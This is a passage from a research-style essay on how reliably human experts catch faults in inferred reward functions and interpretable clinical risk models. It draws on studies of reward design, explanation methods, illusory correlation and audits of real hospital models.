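*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and obtained apparent brain responses from a standard analysis. The paper collects similar results showing that many methods of explaining neural networks can produce plausible explanations of random networks. It recommends comparing a finding with explicit alternatives, including partly trained networks. In the Milton Keynes study, the most useful alternative would be the map from the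 pretrained network before IRL. If roboticists approved that map as often as the final one, their approval would not be evidence of anything learned from the drivers.

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, notes that the shuffled-label test can extend to any type of explanation, given a suitable measure of similarity. For this, developers reviewing rewards can use both a statistical comparison and the reviewers' verdicts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that a method can pass the randomisation tests and still be uninformative for the task. Likewise, a reward that reviewers can distinguish from scrambled ones could still have the wrong trade-offs.

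Biologists have already run a statistical negative control on IRL. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) tracked roundworms on a plate with a temperature gradient and inferred which temperatures, and which rates of temperature change, the worms preferred. Well-fed worms headed for the temperature at which they had grown up and also moved along lines of constant temperature.

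Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether chance could explain these patterns by making 1,000 scrambled versions of the temperature records. Each version kept the original autocorrelation, the degree to which successive readings resemble each other, because otherwise the scrambled records would have been unrealistically jumpy. They refitted the model to every version and found that both patterns were stronger in the real data (p < 0.001 for each). The pattern of heading for a preferred temperature disappeared in worms without a particular type of heat-sensing neuron, so the method also responded to a real change in behaviour. The researchers made these comparisons without expert reviewers, but they could have asked biologists to judge a sample of the maps fitted to scrambled data.

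### Seeing links that are not there

Negative controls are particularly useful because people tend to see the relationships they expect. *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) describes experiments by the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman on a test in which patients draw people. When the Chapmans asked clinical psychologists in 1967 which features of a drawing indicate which traits, 91% linked unusual eyes to suspiciousness and 82% linked a large head to intelligence, although earlier research had contradicted such links.

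The Chapmans then showed students drawings, each with two statements about the person who had supposedly drawn it. They had assigned the statements at random, so the drawings and traits were unrelated. The students still reported the same links that the clinicians had named. A second experiment, with inkblot tests, had similar results.

The people who saw these links in the rigged material were students, not clinicians, but a 1976 experiment by Dowling and Graham suggests that training would not have protected them. The experiment used behavioural statements and the scales of a personality questionnaire, again with no real relationship between them. Undergraduates reported links for six of the ten statements, while graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire reported links for nine.

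The comparison with reward review is imperfect because the students had to estimate relationships from many examples, whereas a clinician can read the sign of a printed weight. But a reviewer who forms an overall impression of dozens of curves or a large cost map faces a similar task. Watts and colleagues explain that people attend to cases that fit their expectations and neglect the rest. A clinician might remember the curves that matched and excuse those that didn't, as Chang and colleagues did with their additive reward. Warning reviewers about this bias may not help much, since warnings have done little to reduce other biases, such as hindsight bias.

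### Plausible weights that work badly

A reviewer who judges every weight carefully may still approve a poor reward, because a reward with reasonable-looking numbers can perform badly. Chen and colleagues compared their learned reward with one they had written by hand, which gave +10 for stable flight and −200 for extreme deviations. For the test, they created 510 faulty approaches by altering recordings of normal flights, adding errors such as a wrong descent rate or a rolling motion near the ground. A senior instructor pilot confirmed that the faults resembled the early signs of real unstable approaches, but did not review either reward.

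Chen and colleagues measured how well each reward separated normal from faulty flights by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty flight scores worse than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. The hand-written reward had an AUROC of 0.685, although they say its penalties "appeared reasonable". The average value of the states under the learned reward reached 0.928, and combining that value with a measure of how far each transition fell short of the best available one raised this to 0.941. One possible cause of the hand-written reward's low AUROC is that a single −200 cancels twenty +10s, so a few seconds can dominate the score for a whole flight.

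The result is stronger evidence that the hand-written weights are poor than that the learned ones are good. Counting the share of time in state 13, which requires no learning, scored 0.926, and a measure of how varied the states were scored 0.936. The researchers had also kept an altered flight only if the change reduced the time in state 13 by more than 5% in the altered part. This favored any score that closely tracks state 13, as the learned reward does.

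Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, made a similar comparison for cars in cities. Their cost function adds up seven features, including speed, comfort, distance to other vehicles and the risk of collision. They set the weights once from a human expert's experience and once with IRL. On 2,246 test scenes, the plans selected with the learned weights were significantly closer to the recorded driving. This test favours the learned weights because IRL fits them to the same kind of recorded driving, whereas an expert might have had other priorities.

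Huang and colleagues also fitted the weights only to the tracks labelled as the self-driving car in each scene, because these contain no aggressive or unsafe behaviour. A reviewer who found the learned weights suitably cautious would partly be approving this choice of training data.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that predictions usually don't depend on exact weights. When somebody has chosen relevant variables and knows whether each one raises or lowers the outcome, equal weights often predict almost as well as carefully fitted ones. Dawes found that even randomly sized weights with the right signs could outperform expert judges.

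A calculation shows why. Take six features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and suppose every pair has a correlation of 0.5. One score gives all six a weight of 1, and another gives them weights of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. If Σ is the table of correlations between the features, the correlation between the two scores is

1ᵀΣw / √(1ᵀΣ1 × wᵀΣw) = 73.5 / √(21 × 266) = 0.98

where 1 is the list of equal weights and w the list of unequal ones. Even with uncorrelated features, the scores would have a correlation of 0.90. A clinician who thinks the last feature matters six times as much as the first will therefore rank most patients in nearly the same order as one who thinks they matter equally. The hand-written flight penalties lie outside this comfortable case, because they put an enormous weight on something rare.

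The circularity is worse if, as Dawes argued, most of the predictive power comes from choosing the right variables and the direction of each one's effect. A reward can then predict well largely because of decisions the designers made before fitting it, and both the reviewer's approval and the model's accuracy may reflect those decisions. The demonstrations mainly determine the relative sizes of the weights, which are the hardest part for a reviewer to judge and have little effect on accuracy. These sizes can still matter if a machine always takes the best-scoring option, because a small change in the weights can reverse its choice between two close options.

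### When the designers' knowledge is right

Reviewers do not approve every reward built from sensible features, so the circularity argument is not decisive. The intensivist questioned some of the creatinine penalties even though clinicians had helped choose the features. Chang and colleagues rejected their linear reward because some of its signs were wrong, although its features were ones a doctor would obviously consider. These objections were possible because the designers had left the signs free. If Chang and colleagues had fixed the signs in advance, their linear reward would have looked more sensible, but they would have lost a warning that a straight line did not suit the data.

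Assumptions can also make a reward more accurate. Yamaguchi and colleagues penalised large differences between neighbouring states, which makes the result smoother and easier to accept by eye. In their first test, on simulated worms whose preferences they knew, the penalty also reduced the squared error by 88.1%. A short list of features can help similarly if it includes what the demonstrators cared about.

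Training on demonstrations can also reverse the designers' judgments. In the Milton Keynes maps, the hand-made height rule wrongly treated slopes as obstacles, because the ground in a sloping cell can cover a large range of heights. It also treated some stairs as passable, because each step is low. After IRL, the pretrained network allowed the vehicle onto slopes and kept it off stairs. A roboticist's approval of the map in these places is much better evidence than approval of it at an ordinary wall, because the hand-made rule gave the opposite answer.

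Developers could make such places easy to find by showing the reviewer a map of the differences between the hand-made and final costs. Wulfmeier and colleagues were considering networks that learn only this difference. The map would show new errors as well as corrections. For example, all their learned maps have extra obstacles starting about 13 metres ahead of the vehicle, which is the length of the demonstrated routes.

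## How often reviewers catch errors when the right answer is known

To measure how often reviewers notice a bad reward, researchers need rewards with known faults. The closest experiments use rewards written by hand, rather than inferred from behaviour, for a toy world where a computer can train agents on each reward and measure how well they perform. The participants still had much the same job as a reviewer, because they had to read a few numbers and judge what a machine would do with them.

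### Choosing between two rewards

Muslimani and colleagues recruited 11 people who had done research on reinforcement learning. Their toy world, Hungry-Thirsty, is a 4 × 4 grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 and stays thirsty until it drinks. The aim is to be free of hunger for as many of an episode's 200 steps as possible. Each reward has four numbers, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

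Participants first studied videos of 12 episodes, which a supposed domain expert had ranked. They then chose from pairs of rewards the one that better reflected the expert's preferences. The researchers established the right answers by training agents on every reward, using three learning algorithms with many settings. When participants had only the rewards and the ranked videos, they chose the better reward 65% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and 55% of the participants did no better than guessing.

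Each person made only four choices of this kind, so luck matters. If everyone had guessed, about 69% would have got two or fewer right. At least three people got all four right, which a person who guesses has a one in sixteen chance of doing. It seems that a few participants could read the rewards well and many could hardly read them at all. Six people spent more time on the bare rewards than on those with extra help, and still did worse on them. One participant found it "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess" the result.

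The pairs show why. In one, (−5, 0, 3.25, 5) and (−5, 1.5, 3.25, 5) differ in a single number and rank the four states in the same sensible order, but agents averaged 31.6 steps without hunger when trained on the first and 1.2 when trained on the second. In another pair, the better reward looks worse. The better reward, (−3.7, 0, −3.1, 5.1), penalises an agent for being thirsty even when it has just eaten, while the failing reward, (−3, 1.5, 3, 5), rises smoothly from the worst state to the best. In 11 of the 12 pairs, the failing reward gives a positive number for being hungry but not thirsty, and the better one gives zero or less.

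Even the better rewards produced agents that averaged only 30 to 52 steps without hunger, compared with about 96 for the best possible policy. Picking the better of two rewards is also easier than what most reviewers have to do, because a clinician usually sees one inferred reward and has to decide whether it is good enough. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often reviewers wrongly reject sound rewards.

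### Ranking states by how good they seem

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of the same toy world, explains the trouble with rewarding hunger. In the study, 30 people trained in reinforcement learning had an hour to write a reward, choose a learning algorithm and train agents. 53% of the final rewards did not encode the task, meaning that even a perfect learner would have done the wrong thing in some layouts of the grid.

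Most of these faults depended on where the food and water were placed. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards worked, but when they were farthest apart, only 14 did. The software picked a layout at random each time a participant trained a new agent, so they could watch a reward succeed and have no sign that it would fail in another layout.

Booth and colleagues recorded what participants said as they worked. Most (83%) chose reward values according to how good it is to be in each state, and only 30% mentioned that an agent adds up its rewards over time. One participant reasoned that the best state should get 1, the worst should get −1, and being free of thirst is better than being free of hunger. This participant chose (−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1), and the best policy under that reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking.

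A rough calculation shows how this happens. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the grid, and the agent turns back as soon as it becomes thirsty. An average trip then has about six steps of walking out, four of eating and six of walking back thirsty, which earn

6 × 0.3 + 4 × 1 − 6 × 1 = −0.2

An agent that stays at the water collects 0.3 per step for about ten steps, loses 1 when it becomes thirsty, and drinks at once. It earns 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2, so it never goes to eat. If the 0.3 were −0.3, the trip to eat would lose 3.8 over 16 steps and waiting would lose 4 over 11, so the trip would be better.

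The error is that being only hungry earns too much reward compared with the gain from eating and what the agent loses by walking while thirsty. The sign alone doesn't matter here, because every episode lasts 200 steps, so adding 1 to all four numbers would make none of them negative and would leave the best policy unchanged. Another participant saw the danger and said that a positive reward for being only hungry was "not the way to go". The reward this person selected still gave that state 0.5, and it failed when the food and water were far apart.

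These participants were writing rewards, not reviewing them, but a reviewer who checks a table entry by entry also judges how good each state is. IRL offers some protection against this kind of error because a fitted reward has to explain the recorded behaviour. If demonstrators regularly walked to the food, IRL would be unlikely to produce a reward that favours sitting at the water. That protection covers only the layouts in which people gave demonstrations, and a reviewer who judges the states one by one would probably miss a trade-off that fails in other layouts.

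### A score based on ranked behaviour

The extra help that Muslimani and colleagues offered was their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks several episodes, or compares them in pairs, and a program checks whether the reward's totals put them in the same order. The coefficient is

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

where P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward order the same way, and Q is the number that they order in opposite ways. X₀ counts the pairs that only the reward scores as equal, and Y₀ counts those that only the person considers equal. A value of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means a complete reversal.

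Their worked example has a car that can drive safely (total reward 10), stay parked (0) or crash (−50). A fourth option is a gamble with a 90% chance of driving safely and a 10% chance of crashing, which is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4 on average. The reward therefore puts safe driving first, followed by the gamble, parking and crashing. A sensible person would rather park than take the gamble, but would agree with the rest of the order. Four options make six pairs, of which five agree and one does not, so

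σ = (5 − 1) / √(6 × 6) = 0.67

A reviewer who read only the three totals would see a large penalty for crashing and might well approve. Parking would be better than the gamble only if the crash penalty were more than 90. Few people could tell by looking whether a crash should score −50 or −100, but most could say whether they would accept a one-in-ten risk of crashing.

Participants chose the better reward 93% of the time when they saw the coefficient beside each reward, and 95% when they also saw a chart of the two rankings. They also reported less mental effort, 1.96 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.19 when they saw the rewards alone. They worked faster too, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the measured times excluded the work of producing the expert's ranking.

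The 93% overstates what a real expert's rankings would achieve. No expert took part. The researchers ranked the 12 episodes by the number of steps without hunger and used the same measure to decide which reward in each pair was better. A participant could therefore have done well by picking the reward with the higher coefficient, without reading either one. The result is good evidence that comparing whole episodes reveals faults that people miss in the numbers, but it doesn't show that the participants got better at reading rewards.

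In a hospital, clinicians may also rank histories inconsistently, and Muslimani and colleagues warn that this would make the coefficient misleading. They also prove that harmless shaping is guaranteed to preserve the order only if the episodes start the same way, so a clinician would need to compare patients who started in similar condition. The episodes must include both good and bad ones, which the researchers produced by stopping the agents' training early. Coefficients from just 12 episodes had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with those from 1,200, and using 25 episodes raised this to 0.93.

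### Understanding a reward without testing it

People might miss faults because they misunderstand the numbers. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) tested several ways of explaining a reward. The more features a reward had, the less well participants understood it and the more demanding they found the task. Showing them the reward directly worked well for both simple and complex rewards. For complex ones, summaries that grouped the details also worked well and took less effort.

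This is encouraging for short lists of weights, but a person can understand a reward perfectly and still approve a wrong one. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) argues that when a robot infers a reward, people who can see where it has misunderstood their goals will be able to teach it more efficiently. To see this, they must compare the displayed reward with what they want, which is harder than remembering what the reward contains.

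Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that people can easily work out a robot's behaviour from its weights. Their delivery robot has a reward of −3 for crossing mud and −1 for each step. Anyone can see that the robot is penalized for crossing mud, but it takes a calculation to see that it will walk two extra steps around a single patch and not four. That calculation is easy with two features, but a reviewer cannot do it mentally with ten features and uncertain outcomes. The paper cites an earlier study suggesting that people understand a robot's policy better when they see demonstrations along with the numbers.

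More recent work has not closed this gap. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) observes that researchers have studied how machines learn from people's feedback much more than whether people can tell if their feedback improved the machine.

### Readable models that predict prices

Larger experiments exist for predictive models, which estimate a price or a diagnosis and have no reward. The main experiments predate 2025, so their software is out of date, but their results depend mostly on how people read explanations.

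*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model that was a weighted sum, like a linear reward. Some saw its weights and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, and the researchers made the two versions' rounded predictions match on nearly every apartment, so that only the presentation varied.

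The model valued each bathroom at $350,000 and did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. It therefore overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who could see the weights corrected this prediction less than people who could not. The second experiment, with prices closer to those in the rest of the country, gave the same result. Seeing two weights helped people predict the model's prices but not notice when they were wrong.

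The later experiments suggest that the weights distracted people from the apartment. When participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing any model, those who later saw the weights corrected the errors better than in the earlier experiments. When the researchers added a note that an apartment's layout was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

The kind of error is the part of this result most relevant to inferred rewards. The model lacked an interaction between two features, and a reader had to think of it without any prompt. None of the listed weights was obviously wrong, because a second bathroom does add value to most apartments. An intensivist who reads separate weights for blood pressure and vasopressor dose could similarly overlook that a normal pressure means something different in a patient who needs a high dose to maintain it. However,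 an intensivist knows far more about patients than the participants knew about apartments, and nobody asked the participants to judge the weights themselves.

### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

Medical training did not protect people from a model's errors in a similar test with chest X-rays. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Each saw some cases without help, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from one the researchers had deliberately biased. About half also saw an explanation of each prediction.

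Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the planted errors. The model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia in any patient aged 80 or over. The explanation, a heat map over the X-ray, highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from a baseline of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
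| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased models (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have had no effect or may have recovered more than half of the loss. Jabbour and colleagues can rule out only a full recovery, because accuracy with the heat maps was still clearly below the baseline.

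Such a bias would be easier to spot in a linear reward, where reviewers could question a listed weight that adds a large amount for patients over 80, than in a heat map that highlights the ribs. These results therefore apply more to neural rewards and cost maps than to tables of weights. The researchers also measured the clinicians' diagnoses, not their opinions of the model, so some clinicians may have distrusted a heat map and followed the prediction anyway.

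*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which explanations added little even though the model was sound. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with the model's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, so there is still little firm evidence.

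### Faults that nobody has mentioned

Whether a reviewer knows what to look for makes a large difference. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to depend on an irrelevant signal, such as a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as flawed only if adding the signal to an image switched its answer to a particular class more than 85% of the time.

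They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible irrelevant signals but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
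|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the flawed model. Heat maps and concept scores lowered its median rating by a point, to the middle of the scale. Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores gave it a 2. Concept scores measure how much a model depends on a concept named in advance, such as "text tag", so they can reveal a fault only if somebody has already thought of it.

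The warning also lowered the rating of the sound model from 4 to 3 among people who saw concept scores. Suspicious reviewers may catch more faults partly because they trust everything less, so a catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate. Heat maps often highlighted the tag even when the model did not use it, so a roboticist relying on such a map could also reject a network that was working properly.

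*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may reveal unknown signals after all, and proposes a way to compare explanation methods on this task. This comparison is useful for choosing a display, but a busy clinician may still miss the necessary information in an explanation that contains it.

### Which errors people catch

The kind of error seems to matter at least as much as the reviewer's expertise.

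| Error | Closest evidence | Result | How far it applies to inferred rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed sign | Chang and colleagues' inspection of their own rewards | They rejected a reward for coma but excused one for low blood oxygen | Directly, but this was not a controlled test |
| Penalty of the wrong size | Booth and colleagues | Some participants corrected a penalty after noticing its effect on the agent | Partly; a reviewer needs to see behaviour as well as weights |
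| Wrong trade-off | Muslimani and colleagues | 65% correct from the numbers alone | Fairly well for short tables of rewards; less for long ones |
| Missing feature or interaction | Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Visible weights made people correct an error less | Uncertain; the participants were not experts |
| Reliance on an irrelevant signal | Jabbour and colleagues; Adebayo and colleagues | Explanations helped little unless people knew what to look for | Mainly to neural rewards and cost maps |

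Reversed signs and absurd sizes are probably the easiest errors to catch, because a reviewer can compare one number with common knowledge in the field. None of these experiments tested this directly, for example by planting a reward for coma and counting how many clinicians objected. The hand-written rewards offer only indirect support. Most of them worked in the easy layout, so the people who wrote them got at least the broad direction right.

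Reward sizes are easier to judge once a person thinks about what the agent will do. One participant in Booth and colleagues' study realised that the penalty for being hungry and thirsty was too large because the agent would keep receiving it all the way back to the water. Half of the participants explicitly noted an apparent error at least once before changing a reward, though many still finished with a reward that failed.

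## Errors found in reviews of real clinical models

Researchers who plant faults in a model can count the ones a reviewer misses. In the blinded test reported in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), for example, a language model found the planted flaws in 96% of runs. When clinicians review a real model, nobody knows beforehand what is wrong with it, so a review that finds five errors may have caught all of them or only a few.

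Nearly all the evidence of this kind comes from risk models, which predict an outcome such as death or readmission. These models are not inferred rewards, but people read their curves in much the same way as the shape functions of an additive reward. Reviewers of risk models have one advantage over reviewers of rewards, because hospital records show which patients died or were readmitted.

### Four hours with 85 functions

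Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) describe such a review in unusual detail in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*. They wanted to predict which patients at the University Hospital Münster would return to intensive care, or die, within three days of leaving it. This happened after 5.7% of the 15,589 stays in their data. Their model adds up 80 curves and five heat maps. Each curve raises or lowers the predicted risk according to one feature, such as the patient's age, and each heat map does the same for a pair of features.

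A senior physician from the intensive care units, a senior physician responsible for the department's data infrastructure, and the model's developer read all 85 functions together. They had agreed beforehand on four kinds of problem to look for. For each function, they settled what it showed, checked it for the four problems, and decided whether any problem justified removing it. The review took four hours, or about three minutes per function.

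| Problem | Functions that had it | Removed for it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats an unfair disparity in care | 0 | 0 |
| Artefact of how the data came about | 8 | 6 |
| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 |
| Nobody could work out its effect | 17 | 10 |

In total, 33 functions had a problem, and the team removed 18 of them. These totals are smaller than the column sums because some functions had more than one problem. The team kept the other 15, apparently including seven that it thought contradicted medical knowledge. Its rule was to remove a function only if the problem was clear and affected many patients.

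Five of the artefacts came from one blood test, the partial thromboplastin time, which measures how long blood takes to clot. One of these curves gave a lower risk to patients whose longest clotting time in the last three days was between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds. From histograms of the patients' values, the team recognised that the hospital had changed its measurement procedure in 2019. The band of low risk reflected the old procedure for heart surgery patients, so it would not hold for future patients. According to Hegselmann and colleagues, nobody had raised this problem before the review.

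Removing a function because it is hard to interpret is weaker evidence that the function was wrong. The team removed all five heat maps, which were the most influential functions in the model, because they could see what each one showed but not what it implied for patients. The heat maps may have been spurious, or they may have shown real patterns that the physicians had never had reason to think about.

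### Did the review make the model more accurate?

Hegselmann and colleagues write that the inspection improved performance on held-out patients, but whether it did depends on which model the final one is compared with. The table shows AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which is about 0.06 for guessing and suits rare outcomes better.

| Model | Precision-recall area | AUROC |
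|---|---|---|
| All 1,423 single-feature curves | 0.151 | 0.652 |
| 80 curves that a program selected | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| 80 curves and five heat maps, as reviewed | 0.113 | 0.646 |
| 67 curves left after the review | 0.119 | 0.680 |

Both measures are higher for the revised model than for the model the team reviewed. But the developer could have raised the AUROC to 0.681 without consulting a physician, by leaving out the five heat maps. Removing 13 more curves left the AUROC almost unchanged and lowered the other measure from 0.130 to 0.119. The paper also states that inspection raised the AUROC compared with a model trained on all the single-feature curves. This is true of the model with 1,423 curves, but most of those curves had been removed before the review began.

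With standard deviations of about 0.02, the differences between the 80-curve and 67-curve models are too small to mean much. The figures show only that the team removed 13 curves with little or no loss of accuracy. The team tested on the most recent data, where the old clotting pattern should have been least reliable, yet removing the five clotting curves produced no visible gain, so accuracy figures alone would probably not have revealed the fault.

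The paper is also inconsistent about whether two of the curves were removed. Its illustrations show the haematocrit (the share of red cells in the blood) and carbon dioxide curves as removed, but its full list has both still in the model. The haematocrit curve has a high risk between about 25% and 28.5% and a lower risk on either side, which the team considered contrary to medical knowledge.

### Explanations without evidence

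Hegselmann and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers tended to construct explanations for curves without clear evidence. The reviewers also relied more on the model when a curve was hard to read, assuming the algorithm had found something useful. Most functions had at least a partial problem, so the line between keeping and removing a function was vague. The researchers expect that different reviewers would often disagree, but they could not measure this with only one team.

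These admissions are a reason to trust the 18 removals more than the 67 approvals, because a reviewer who can explain almost any curve will approve almost all of them. The age curve stayed in the Münster model even though nobody could explain its peak at 60.

The team also found it unnatural to judge one feature at a time, because physicians normally combine many measurements and follow a patient's whole history. They could examine only the features the selection program had kept, and Hegselmann and colleagues note that it may have discarded important confounders.

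An explanation can be much harder to check than to propose. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) learned treatment policies from three hand-written rewards and condensed them into recommendations for 19 types of patient, so that clinicians could inspect each one. Two of the policies recommended no treatment for the two types with the most severe hypotension. The researchers suggest that doctors may have seen no way to save these patients, and that the program therefore estimated little benefit from treating them.

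Zhang and colleagues read the notes of 50 patients to find out why doctors had departed from the recommendations. The notes contained general plans, such as "wean vasopressor as tolerated", but no reasons for particular actions. The only option left was to ask other clinicians to suggest explanations, which has the same problem that the Münster team described.

### A prediction window that started too early

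A review in Glasgow uncovered a programming mistake during the development of a model for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. The model, described in *Supporting long-term condition management* (Burns, Cushing and colleagues, 2024), predicted whether a patient would return to hospital within 90 days of a respiratory admission. The developers showed clinicians a chart of how strongly each feature raised or lowered individual predictions. In the chart, a long hospital stay in the past year lowered the predicted risk of readmission.

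The clinicians had expected the opposite, so the data scientists looked for a cause. They found that the 90-day readmission window began at admission instead of at discharge. Patients who stayed for 90 days or more were still in hospital when the window closed, so they could not be counted as readmitted. The mistake would also have affected shorter stays. A patient who stayed for 60 days had only 30 days left in the window after discharge, while one who stayed for two days had 88.

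Burns and colleagues corrected the window. They warn that without the chart they might have missed the error, and the model could have overlooked high-risk patients. The clinicians caught the error because it reversed a relationship they knew. If the same kind of mistake had made long stays look more dangerous than they are, the chart would have matched their expectations and probably nobody would have investigated.

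The team had held similar sessions for a model that predicted death within 12 months. The clinicians found its workings plausible, saw no obvious bias, and later approved it without changes. The model may well be sound, but the sessions could not have revealed an error that exaggerated a relationship the clinicians already believed in.

*Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management* (2024) describes a similar error in a model that predicts who will develop high blood pressure. Some of its strongest predictors were drugs for high blood pressure, which suggested that the data included patients who already had the condition. The researchers had meant to exclude these patients, but some remained because of alternative spellings, coding errors and missing links between drugs and their categories. After consulting clinicians, the researchers removed them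 and retrained the model. Its AUROC fell slightly, from 0.924 to 0.922, because those patients had been easy to predict, so a developer who judged the change by accuracy alone would have rejected it.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known error of this kind was found in the mid-1990s, when a large American project used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that those at high risk could be admitted and the rest treated at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one program, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

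Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. The rule that asthma lowered the risk of death was therefore correct for patients who received that care, but using it to decide who needed a hospital bed would have been dangerous, because asthmatic patients would have been sent home.

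The project's neural networks were more accurate than logistic regression, a model with one weight per feature, with an AUROC of 0.86 versus 0.77 on one dataset. The researchers still decided against using the networks on patients because, although they could have corrected the asthma problem, they could not know what similar patterns a network contained. The logistic regression had also learned that asthma was protective, but they could fix that by changing the weight.

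About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to data on 14,199 of these patients. The asthma effect appeared again. A history of chest pain and chronic lung disease also appeared to lower the risk of death, which the original project had not recognised. The researchers suspect the same cause, since these patients may also receive earlier and more aggressive care, but they recommend investigating further before anyone edits the curves.

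*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) estimates from the same source of data that asthma lowered the odds of death by 20%, chronic lung disease by 18% and chest pain by more than 30%. The 1990s researchers had overlooked the largest of these effects, that of chest pain. Perhaps it is easier to see that asthma should not protect anyone from pneumonia than to know how chest pain should affect the risk.

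Caruana and colleagues also found that the heart rate curve showed no difference in risk between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The data contained no recorded heart rates in that range. Someone had apparently treated them all as normal and entered them as zero, the same value used for heart rates nobody had measured. A clinician who saw only the curve might have approved it, because clinicians would expect risk to be flat across the normal range.

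Jumps in the risk of death at about age 67 and again at about 86 also remained unexplained. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed people's health insurance or activity, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, but they also consider overfitting and correlations with other features. They warn against reading the curves causally, since adding or removing a feature can change the curves for the others.

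### Looking for suspicious curves automatically

Lengerich and colleagues developed tests that find jumps and reversals without a reader. To test for a jump, they replace that part of the curve with a straight line and calculate

T = ℓ(f) − ℓ(f̃)

where f is the fitted curve, f̃ is the straightened version, and ℓ measures how well each explains the recorded deaths. A large positive T means that the jump fits the data better than a gradual slope. To find reversals, they look for places where a rising risk begins to fall. They ignore U-shaped curves because these usually have a healthy range in the middle.

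They then compared the suspicious places with the treatments patients received, using intensive care records from the same Boston hospital as the hypotension studies. The modelled risk for blood sodium falls above 150 milliequivalents per litre, although such levels are dangerous. Doctors give more water and electrolytes at those levels. The modelled risk for creatinine is highest between 3 and 5 milligrams per decilitre and then declines, while the use of continuous dialysis rises sharply at 3 and again at 6.

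These comparisons are better evidence than an explanation a reviewer thinks of on the spot, but they do not prove that treatment caused the reversals, and Lengerich and colleagues call for prospective studies. Developers could run the same search for jumps and reversals on the curves of an inferred reward, measuring how well the reward explains the recorded actions instead of measuring deaths. The reviewer could then spend more than three minutes on the curves that need it.

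### Reading simulated patients in place of weights

Some faults do not appear in weights or curves. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) compared patients' medical records with what a model predicted would happen to them under its own treatment policy. They reproduced a well-known model for treating sepsis, using 20,090 intensive care admissions from MIMIC-III. The model has four-hour time steps, 750 patient states, and 25 possible combinations of fluids and vasopressors.

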